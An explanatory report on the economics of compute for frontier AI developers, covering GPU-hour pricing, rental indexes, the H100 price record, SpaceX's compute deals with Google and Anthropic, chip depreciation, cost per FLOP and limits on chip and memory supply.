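# Compute prices and frontier AI developers: how the cost of computation affects AI capability, safety and strategy

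## What compute is and how its price reaches an AI developer

Compute is the computation used to develop and run AI models. Companies get it by buying chips or renting time on someone else's. It is the largest expense for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

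The price of compute became a pressing question in 2026, when rents for existing chips rose. Many buyers had expected rents to keep falling, Carmen Li of the price-data firm Silicon Data recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* recorded increases even for a six-year-old model. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more compute than it had. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" over projects the company lacked the compute to pursue.

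### Chips and units

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called parameters. To produce text, a computer multiplies numbers representing the text so far by the parameters and adds up the results, billions of times over. An AI chip can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, or graphics processing units, which were originally designed for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job.

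One such multiplication or addition is a FLOP, an arithmetic operation on real numbers. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three-quarters of a word, and as a rule of thumb each token takes two FLOP for every parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that still serves as the industry's yardstick, can do at most about a million billion FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and real programs get well below that. (FLOP counts an amount of work. FLOP per second is a speed, and people often confuse the two.)

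Chip time is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour. Sellers don't charge by the FLOP because the amount of work a chip gets through depends on the program. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, for instance, defines a market price in dollars per GPU-hour for each of three Nvidia chips. A newer chip does more computation in an hour than an older one, so a GPU-hour price means little without the name of the chip.

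Large deals use a different unit, the megawatt of compute, meaning the chips and equipment that one megawatt of data-center power can run. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This measure counts chips of all kinds by how many H100s would match their peak speed. The estimate works out to roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

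The consultancy BCG gives the hourly rent for an H100 as $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. Renting 900 of them, which use about a megawatt, for a full year would cost about $15 million at the earlier rate and $21 million at the later one. The lower figure is close to an estimate based on OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Dividing that spending by the midpoint of the capacity range gives about $13 million per megawatt, though this method is crude. Newer chips cost less per unit of computing power and large customers negotiate discounts, so a developer should expect to pay less than these H100 estimates.

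### Who sells to whom

Compute passes through several hands before it reaches a developer, and the unit of price changes on the way.

| Seller | Buyer | What changes hands | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and memory makers, such as TSMC and SK Hynix | Chip designers | Processors and memory | Dollars per wafer or memory part |
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Cloud companies, and some developers | Chips and whole servers | Dollars per chip or server |
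| Hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) and neoclouds (CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale) | Developers | Chip time | Dollars per GPU-hour, or a monthly fee for a block of capacity |
| Developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Businesses and the public | Use of a model | Dollars per million tokens, or a subscription |

A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company, while a neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. In practice, the categories in the table overlap. Google and Amazon design their own chips and rent them out. They have also invested in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, they sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times reported. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, a direct rival of Anthropic, agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the passage of SpaceX's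 share prospectus that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models and older uses such as choosing what appears in a social media feed.

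When hardware prices rise, rental prices rise later and by less. *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, in The New Indian Express, reports that one Nvidia workstation chip cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and later listed at $16,000, partly because of a memory shortage. Yet the head of CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, expected GPU rents in India to rise by only 15–20% over the following 12 to 18 months. CloudPe had bought much of its stock before the increase, so its costs were an average of old and new prices. This is one seller's forecast, but the same averaging happens at any cloud company that bought many of its chips before a price rise.

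Rents can also rise when the cost of supplying compute has not changed. Adding chips and buildings takes months or years, so when demand jumps, renters compete for a nearly fixed supply and the owners of existing chips earn more. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the tight market in early 2026. This makes it harder to judge how higher prices affect the two companies, because the surge in customers that increased their need for chips also brought in the revenue to pay for them.

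AI developers buy chip time and sell tokens, so they have to watch both prices, which need not move together. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the two moved in opposite directions during 2026. As a hypothetical example, if a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that hour, a million tokens cost $1 in chip time. If the rent rises by 30% while better software raises output by 50%, that cost falls to about 87 cents. Competition can also push token prices down, and Phillips points to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

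### What a developer uses compute for

Most compute at a developer goes to one of four uses.

- Experiments. Researchers train a dozen small models, each on a slightly different mix of text, to find out which mix produces the best programmer. Customers never see these models.
- The final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. In its prospectus of May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that it was training its Grok 5 model at the second Colossus site.
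- Serving. A customer pastes in a long letter and asks for a shorter one, and the chips run the finished model for a few seconds.
- Internal use. An engineer at Anthropic has Claude look for a fault in Anthropic's own code.

Serving and internal use are both inference, which means running a model after training it. R&D compute includes experiments, final training runs and generating training data. Even a company with millions of users may spend most of its compute on other work, as Anthropic does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and free access to Claude took the rest. The same chips can usually do any of these jobs, and Anthropic manages its compute as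 "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

### Input prices, elasticity and opportunity cost

In economics, an input is anything a firm buys to make something else, and the input price is what the firm pays per unit. A bakery that buys 100 kilograms of butter a week at $10 a kilogram spends $1,000. When the price rises 10% to $11, the weekly bill rises to $1,045 if the baker uses slightly less butter in the recipes and buys 95 kilograms, but falls to $880 if the baker switches half the range to oil and buys 80.

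Price elasticity of demand puts a number on the difference. It is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by one percent. The baker who trims has an elasticity of about −0.5 and the one who switches has an elasticity of about −2. For small changes, with ε for the elasticity,

percentage change in the bill ≈ (1 + ε) × percentage change in the price.

So a price rise makes the bill larger if ε is between 0 and −1, and smaller if ε is below −1. A price cut has the opposite effects. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power.

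An elasticity measures how much a buyer's purchases change when the price changes and nothing else does. In the compute market, other things almost always change too, so an elasticity calculated from just two dates is usually wrong. Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, in a year when rental prices were rising. This doesn't show that higher prices made the company want more compute, because its annualized revenue had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. It would presumably have bought even more compute at lower prices.

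Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of a thing. Suppose the baker had signed a contract for butter at $10 a kilogram before the price rose to $11. If the café next door would pay $11 for a kilogram, the relevant cost of using it in croissants is still $11, not the $10 on the invoice.

Chip time, too, costs a developer what it could have earned from the best alternative use, which depends partly on whether the developer may sublet. A developer that has committed to rent GPUs at $2 an hour and could sublet them at $3 gives up $3 for each GPU-hour it uses for experiments. If it may not sublet but is turning customers away, it gives up what those customers would have paid, minus the other expenses of serving them. That may be far more than $3. Companies that own their chips also face opportunity costs. Google pays no rent on its TPUs, but its cloud business cannot rent out a TPU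 while DeepMind is using it.

### The routes by which a price change acts

A change in the price of compute can alter a developer's compute bill, its mix of people and compute, the design of its models, the split of its compute between customers and research, the balance between rivals, and spending on safety.

A developer's compute bill changes less than the market price when it has long contracts. Suppose a company buys 80% of its GPU-hours under contract and 20% on the spot market, where it pays the going price without commitment, and both initially cost $2 per GPU-hour. If the spot price rises 50%, to $3, and the company buys as much as before, its total bill rises by only 10%. The rest of the increase comes as contracts are renewed, which may take years.

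Research takes both people and compute, and a developer can shift between them. When compute gets more expensive, the developer might hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. It is an open question whether researchers and compute substitute well, as butter and oil do in many recipes, or poorly, as bakers and ovens do.

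Engineers can also change the model. A smaller model needs fewer FLOP per token, and training it for longer can recover some of the lost capability. Engineers can also limit how long a model reasons before it answers, or look for gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. These gains are worth more when compute is more expensive.

When capacity is short, serving customers and doing research compete for the same chips. A developer can raise its prices, ration its customers or postpone experiments. According to BCG, providers long chose rationing, with subscribers paying the same flat fee but facing usage limits and queues when compute ran short. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving its business customers to a $20 fee per seat plus a charge for every token, and it linked the change to the shortage.

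When compute prices rise, a developer that owns its chips or signed long contracts before the increase gains an advantage over one that has to rent at the new price. A developer with spare chips can also sell compute to others. Small companies tend to have the least protection. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* cites a cloud executive who said that customers in India renewing one-year contracts for H100s faced price increases of 50–70%.

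Safety work also uses compute. Researchers need it to test models for dangerous behavior, and some safeguards use it for as long as the model is in service. For example, if a developer has a second model, a tenth the size of the main one, read every conversation for signs of misuse, serving takes up to about a tenth more computation. This extra computation is part of the safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. When compute prices rise, this monitoring costs more, and a company short of chips has a reason to cut it. Higher prices also make the next, more capable model more expensive to train, so they could either improve or worsen safety overall.

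## Finding the price a developer actually pays

The hourly rate for renting an H100 depends on how long the buyer commits, how many chips it rents and who is selling. Keenable's *The cheapest H100s rent for $1.60–$1.79 an hour* (2026) compared 13 cloud companies in August 2026 and found offers from $1.60 an hour to Oracle's list price of $10. The offers were for different products. Some let the seller interrupt the customer's work, others require a long commitment, and the memory and ordinary processors that come with the chip also vary. So it helps to decide which kind of price the question calls for before looking up a number.

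### Spot, contract, list price or large deal

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by length of commitment. The shortest commitments are spot rentals, on-demand rentals and contracts of under three months. On-demand customers can start and stop as they like, at a rate the seller posts. Sellers rarely change that rate. When demand rises, they rent out more of their chips first and raise the rate later, so the share of chips in use is a better early sign of a shortage than the rate. For contracts of three months to three years, buyers and sellers negotiate rates privately. Frontier developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

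Most of the money in the rental market goes through contracts, so a developer's bill this year depends mainly on what it signed in earlier years. The cost of adding capacity is closer to the price in the latest large deals. The spot price matters to a developer mostly as an opportunity cost if it could sublet chips, or as a direct cost if it rents a few extra to get through a busy month.

List prices are the easiest to find but the least useful for estimating what a frontier developer pays. IntuitionLabs, citing the cost-tracking firm CloudZero, gives a median on-demand H100 rate of $4.17 an hour at specialist GPU clouds and $7.89 at hyperscalers. On Vast.ai, a marketplace for spare capacity, the median was $2.00. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips negotiates its own price, so it doesn't pay any of these rates.

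### How the indexes work and why they disagree

Several firms publish price indexes for chip time. They differ in what they count as a price.

SemiAnalysis runs two price indexes. For its one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the results against actual transactions, including some that it arranges itself. It computes its hourly composite index mostly from prices it collects online, and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. A filter rejects implausible jumps in a seller's price. For the H100, SemiAnalysis blends its survey results into the composite gradually, so that a new survey doesn't cause a sudden change.

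Ornn, a company building financial products for hedging compute prices, publishes an index of transaction prices. Silicon Data publishes hourly rates for several chips. Other trackers collect advertised rates and take the median.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, nearly 30% higher. A gap of about this size is to be expected. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers usually get better rates, while the advertised median counts a small seller with a high price and no customers as much as a large one.

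The disagreement over Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is harder to explain. According to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Silicon Data priced the B200 at just under $5 an hour in early 2026 and at $5.50–5.80 in August, a rise of between 10% and 20%. The investor Tunguz noted that the same chip rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. SemiAnalysis' composite for April was $3.68. An analyst using only Ornn would conclude that B200 rents had doubled in the spring, while one using only Silicon Data would see a modest increase.

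This is probably partly because transaction prices swing more when few unreserved chips are left and a handful of urgent buyers can set the price. A price change measured from one firm's January figure to another firm's October figure can be badly wrong. It is safer to measure changes over time with one index and use the others to check the price level.

### The H100 record from 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest useful price record. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*, Nvidia charged $36,999 a month for a cloud server with eight H100s in 2023, when the chip was scarce. That is about $6.30 per GPU-hour. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* (2024) describes how cloud companies pressed customers in 2023 to commit for three to five years at more than $4 per GPU-hour, often with at least half the money up front. By 2024, a similar commitment cost about $2.85 per GPU-hour.

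SemiAnalysis' two series show the fall and the recovery.

| Period | One-year contract, middle half of the market | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
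| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not given |

The midpoint of the contract range rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from its low of $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell by four cents. In April the midpoint reached $2.40. The composite did not reflect the shortage. On-demand capacity had sold out by February, so nobody could buy at the posted rates.

The H100 price in Ornn's index fell to about 23% below its January level in the first quarter of 2026, while contract prices were rising, and recovered only in May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

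The evidence since April comes from short-term prices. Silicon Data's H100 rate rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3 in August. The transaction index was $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% from a month earlier. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for chip time, put the cost of running one H100 continuously at $1,966 a month in early November, or about $2.73 an hour. An H100 on flexible terms therefore cost about $2.70 to $3.00 an hour in late 2026, roughly the rate on a one-year contract in 2023.

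In late November SpaceX, a large seller of GPU time, cut its rate for small clusters of the newer Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It also offered H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at about $5 for early 2027, while Ornn's transaction price for that chip was $6.53. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese report, adds that the Blackwell cut applied only to short rentals. Analysts at New Street Research interpreted the cut as bringing small customers close to the rates that large ones already had. Even after the cut, SpaceX charged about twice Silicon Data's August price for a B200.

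### Did H100 rents rise 35% or 54%?

In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a comparison of chip rental prices since January, using Ornn's data. Press reports gave different figures for the increases. Asianet Newsable reported 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, while iXBT reported 54%, 111% and 143%.

The most likely explanation is that iXBT, the Russian outlet, mistook a different comparison for the price rise. Besides the increases since January, a16z compared current rental prices with what they would have been if they had fallen in a straight line over six years. Asianet Newsable reports that they were 9% to 143% above that line. The smallest and largest supposed price rises in the iXBT report are also 9%, for the A100, and 143%, for the H200.

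The H100 figures fit this explanation well. A six-year depreciation line starting from the January price would have fallen about 13% by October, to 87%. A rent at 135% of the January level is then about 55% above the line, close to the 54% in the Russian report. The H200 figures don't fit, since the same calculation gives about 200% instead of 143%. Perhaps a16z started its lines from each chip's launch price, or the two accounts are based on data from different days. The 35% figure is better for the H100, because Asianet Newsable reports it separately from the comparison with depreciation.

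a16z also has a conflict of interest. It cites Ornn's data, and its crypto arm announced in *Investing in Ornn* that it had invested in the company. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Silicon Data's H100 series rose even more than Ornn's, by about 50% between January and August. But Ornn's B200 series rose several times as much as Silicon Data's, so the conflict is a reason to want a second source for B200 prices.

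### What Google and Anthropic pay SpaceX

Large compute deals are usually secret. SpaceX had to disclose two when it sold shares to the public in 2026, so they are unusually good evidence of what leading AI companies pay for new capacity.

Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) quotes the filing on the deal with Google: $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the equipment that supports them. (Some accounts round the fee to $900 million.) An average month has 730 hours, so

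$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour.

The rounded fee gives about $11.20. Dividing the fee by the number of chips can mislead, because the contract also covers ordinary processors and memory. But Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* (2026) reports that if SpaceX delivered too few GPUs, Google could accept the smaller number at a proportionally lower fee. The two companies evidently also thought of the fee as a price per GPU.

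The chips are a mixture of GB200s and GB300s, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh (2026), who estimates that Google is paying roughly twice their spot price. Silicon Data's August rate of $5.50–5.80 for the closely related B200 supports this. Dwarkesh explains the premium by saying that a leading developer needs security for its models and its customers' data, and enough chips in one place to use them efficiently, and that the spot market can't offer either. Google was also in a hurry, and described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet demand. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which normally costs extra. Google's price was still a quarter below the rate of about $15 that SpaceX was charging small customers at the time.

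Google pays for every hour, whether it uses the chips or not. If the chips do useful work 80% of the time, the effective price is $14.30 per hour of useful work.

Anthropic's contract is bigger and harder to convert to a price per GPU-hour. The first version, which Willison quoted from SpaceX's prospectus, was for $1.25 billion a month and covered capacity at both the Colossus and Colossus II sites. Anthropic said it would use all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 GPUs. Dividing the fee by that number gives $7.80 per GPU-hour, but this is a ceiling on the average price, because the fee also covered an undisclosed number of chips at Colossus II. The average also combines different kinds of chip. Wccftech (2026) describes the original Colossus as mostly H100s and H200s, with around 30,000 GB200s.

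The two companies then expanded the agreement several times. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). At Google's price, that would rent about 370,000 GPUs. If many of the chips are older and cheaper, the real number is higher. The widely reported total of $120.5 billion through 2029 is an upper limit, since either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. Anthropic may already be giving up some of the capacity, as Sen reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that it won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that Anthropic is likely to keep renting and may want far more capacity.

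### What it costs to own a chip

A developer that buys its own chips pays no rent, so its hourly cost has to come from a calculation:

cost per hour of use = (yearly depreciation + interest + operating costs) ÷ (hours in a year × share of hours used).

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years the equipment is expected to last. The simplest method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount each year.

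One example is the NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts depreciation at $95,000–158,000 a month, which matches a price of about $5.7 million, including installation, spread over five years for the lower figure and three for the higher. Wing estimates that the rack costs $240,000–410,000 a year to operate, depending partly on the price of electricity. This example uses the midpoint, $325,000. It also assumes that the rack is worth nothing at the end of its life, and that the owner borrows the full price at 10% and repays it evenly over that life. The average debt is then half the price, and the interest comes to $285,000 a year.

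With a five-year life, depreciation is $1.14 million a year and the total annual cost is $1.75 million. Running all year, the 72 GPUs would provide 630,720 GPU-hours. If they're in use 80% of the time, each GPU-hour of use costs $3.47.

| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Cost per hour at 80% use | Cost per hour at 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.85 million | $6.86 | $9.14 |
| 3 years | $1.90 million | $4.97 | $6.63 |
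| 5 years | $1.14 million | $3.47 | $4.62 |
| 6 years | $0.95 million | $3.09 | $4.12 |

The assumed life affects the hourly cost far more than the price of electricity does. The hourly cost more than doubles if the assumed life falls from six years to two. Tripling the electricity price from 5 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range Wing considers, adds about 30 cents.

By this calculation, SpaceX's deal with Google is very profitable. At $11.46 per GPU-hour, a rack earns $7.2 million a year, enough to pay back its purchase price in about ten months. This also indicates how much a developer can save by owning instead of renting, if it can get chips, power and a building in time. The advantage is smaller when the market is calmer. IntuitionLabs (2026), again citing CloudZero, says buying an H100 becomes cheaper than renting one after 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use.

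### How long does a chip last?

Cloud companies generally assume their chips will last five or six years. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, uses six, as Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* notes. Critics think this is too long. *GPU Depreciation*, an anonymous wiki page, argues that Nvidia brings out new generations about twice as fast as these schedules imply. If chips are worth using for only two or three years, the companies are reporting about half of their true depreciation and overstating their profits.

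DSHR (2026), in *Mind The GAAP Again*, objects to straight-line depreciation itself. Bitcoin miners depreciated their machines evenly over five years, although the machines earned most of their money early on, and DSHR expects the same mismatch with AI chips. If a chip's rent fell steadily from $3 an hour to nothing over six years, the chip would earn three-quarters of its lifetime rent in the first three. Straight-line depreciation over the same six years would then still value it at half its purchase price, with only a quarter of the income left to come.

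Until October 2025 the H100's rental price followed that path closely. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range had fallen 44% since the first half of 2023, compared with about 42% for a steady six-year decline to zero. Rents then rose, and by April 2026 the midpoint was $2.40, when the steady decline would have put it near $1.50. CoreWeave said in late 2025 that H100 customers were renewing at only 5% below their original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*, and by the following spring SemiAnalysis had seen renewals at the full original rate, some running into 2028. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that demand for openly available models will keep older chips useful.

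This is strong evidence against a useful life of only two or three years for the H100, which is already older than that and still generates revenue. It is weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, at higher prices and during a shortage. For those chips, five years is a reasonable main assumption, with three years used to test the effect of another fall in rental prices.

### Price per GPU-hour, per megawatt and per FLOP

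The GPU-hour is a useful unit for comparing offers of the same chip, and the megawatt is useful for large deals. SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GB300s for 50 megawatts works out to 480 per megawatt. At Google's price, a megawatt of compute therefore costs about $48 million a year. By Nvidia's ratings, those 480 chips do as much computation as about 1,200 H100s, which would cost about $25 million a year at the April 2026 contract price of $2.40 per GPU-hour.

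To find the cost of a research project, an analyst needs the price per FLOP:

cost per FLOP = price per GPU-hour ÷ (peak FLOP per second × 3,600 × share of the peak achieved).

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that achieve 40% of their peak costs about $190 million on H100s at $2.74 an hour. It costs about $175 million on B200s at $5.65 an hour, the middle of Silicon Data's August range. The B200 run is less expensive because a B200 costs about twice as much per hour but does about 2.3 times as much computation. The same run costs nearly $320 million at the price Google pays SpaceX.

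Because of this difference between chips, a rise in the H100's rent doesn't necessarily raise the price of computation by the same percentage for a developer that can switch chips. Overlooking this is the most common error in discussions of compute prices. On SemiAnalysis' composite index, an H100 cost $2.81 an hour in December 2025, and a B200 cost $3.68 an hour in April 2026. A developer that switched would have paid 31% more per hour but about 42% less per FLOP.

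Newer chips don't always make up for higher rents. On Silicon Data's figures, the cheapest FLOP came from an H100 at about $2 an hour in January 2026 and from a B200 in August. Between those months, the lowest cost per FLOP rose by about a quarter, half as much as the H100's rent did.

The table gives performance per dollar at recent prices. It uses Nvidia's peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. Real programs reach perhaps a third to a half of that peak performance.

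| Chip | Source and date of price (2026) | Price per hour | Peak FLOP per dollar, in billions of billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Akash Network, November | $1.49 | 0.75 |
| H100 | Transaction index, October | $2.74 | 1.30 |
| H200 | Ornn, November | $6.53 | 0.55 |
| B200 | Silicon Data, August | $5.50–5.80 | 1.40–1.47 |
| B200 or B300 | SpaceX, small clusters, November | $10–12 | 0.68–0.81 |
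| GB200 and GB300 | Google's deal with SpaceX | $11.46 | 0.79 |

The H200 looks like very poor value here because it costs more to rent than the H100 but has the same peak speed. Renters pay extra for its larger memory, which lets it run bigger models and serve more users at once. Peak FLOP also understates the value of Blackwell chips for serving, since they can work with 4-bit numbers and the H100 can't.

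For serving, cost per token is the better measure, and it has fallen much faster. SemiAnalysis found that Blackwell chips running frontier models in 2026 produced 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation had a year earlier. On its composite index, an H100 rented for $3.34 an hour in the second quarter of 2025, so moving to a B200 at $3.68 would have raised the hourly rent by 10% and cut the chip cost of a token by about 96%. Some of that gain came from better software, and not every model will get all of it, but even a fivefold increase in output would have cut the cost by 78%. In September 2026 Ornn estimated that running an open model on rented chips cost 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if the chips were always busy, and the cost would be twice that if they were busy half the time.

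## Judging where the price is heading

Forecasting compute prices requires estimating how fast supply and demand will grow. If demand at today's prices grows faster than supply, prices rise until some buyers drop out, and if it grows more slowly, prices fall. Supply is easier to forecast because chip factories take years to build and companies announce them in advance. Demand is harder because it depends on what developers will earn from models that don't exist yet.

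### How long can compute keep tripling?

A leading developer's compute has been growing about threefold a year. In an essay of July 2026, Dwarkesh explained the growth in capacity as a product of three factors:

1.4 from better chips × 1.2 from new factories × 1.8 from AI taking chip output away from other products ≈ 3.

The gain from displacing other products will run out first. In 2026 the main families of AI chips are moving to N3, a TSMC manufacturing process also used for phone and laptop processors. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. That is an increase of about 1.4 times, already short of 1.8, and going from 86% to 100% would add less than 1.2 times. After that, compute would grow only about 1.7 times a year, through better chips and new factories. To keep compute tripling,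 factories would have to more than double their output every year.

Diverting chip production from phones wouldn't add much AI computing capacity. Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 N3 wafers for smartphones in 2026 (a wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once). In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. By these figures, all the phone wafers together would make 8 gigawatts of AI chips. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028.

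The factor of 1.2 for new factories may be too low for 2028. TSMC usually stops expanding a process once output reaches its target, but in October 2026 it made an exception for N3. *台積電法說會／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, lists N3 plants that should start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting older equipment to N3, and it expects output of the next process, N2, to more than double in 2027. AI chips will move to N2 as well, where they can again displace phone chips.

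### Machines, memory and buildings

The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest patterns on their wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs $300–400 million. Patel expects them to become the tightest limit on compute by 2028 or 2029.

Patel's estimate starts from the number of times a machine must expose a wafer to light. A gigawatt of Rubin chips, including memory, takes about 2 million exposures. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips each year requires about 3.5 machines. Patel expects around 700 machines to exist by 2030. They could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made no chips for phones, PCs or anything else.

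This ceiling may be too low. ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, about three times the speed in Patel's calculation. Older machines are slower and factories rarely match a rated speed, but any extra throughput would raise the ceiling proportionally. ASML may also build more machines than Patel expected. In March 2026 Patel thought even an aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030. In July ASML (2026) announced a 30% increase for 2027, from about 65 machines, and said it was studying another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) calculates that this would mean roughly 110 machines in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's forecast.

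Even so, ASML expects to fall short of demand in both years. The first phase of its new site in the Netherlands won't be complete until 2029, as Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports. Until then, ASML can sell faster models and upgrade its customers' existing machines.

Memory is a nearer limit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that take about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and Patel doesn't expect meaningful new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Weak sales of phones and PCs won't help much in the meantime. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% drop in consumer shipments would free only about 3% of the world's ordinary memory and HBM combined. Ordinary memory has also become so profitable that suppliers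 have little reason to switch to HBM unless AI companies pay more for it. The shortage therefore raises the cost of each AI chip and limits how many can be made.

Data centers are quicker to build than chip factories, which take two to three years. Amazon has finished data centers in eight months. Experts disagree about whether power is also a bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, as saying that cloud companies told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and not to worry about the rest. Cloud companies had an obvious reason to tell him this, since they want TSMC to make more chips. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia still counted power and grid connections among the limits in April 2026. Patel also cites new restrictions on data centers in several American states.

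The tightest limit on compute supply has changed almost every year, from chip packaging to power to the chips themselves. People often mistakenly assume that the current limit will still be the tightest in 2030. For the next year or two, though, supply can't grow much faster than companies already plan, whatever happens to prices.

### What a megawatt earns

Revenue per megawatt is a developer's yearly revenue divided by the megawatts of compute used to earn it. It limits what the developer can bid for compute, because a company can't keep paying more for compute than it earns from it. Patel puts the cost of a megawatt at $10–15 million a year and Anthropic's yearly revenue per megawatt at as much as $50 million.

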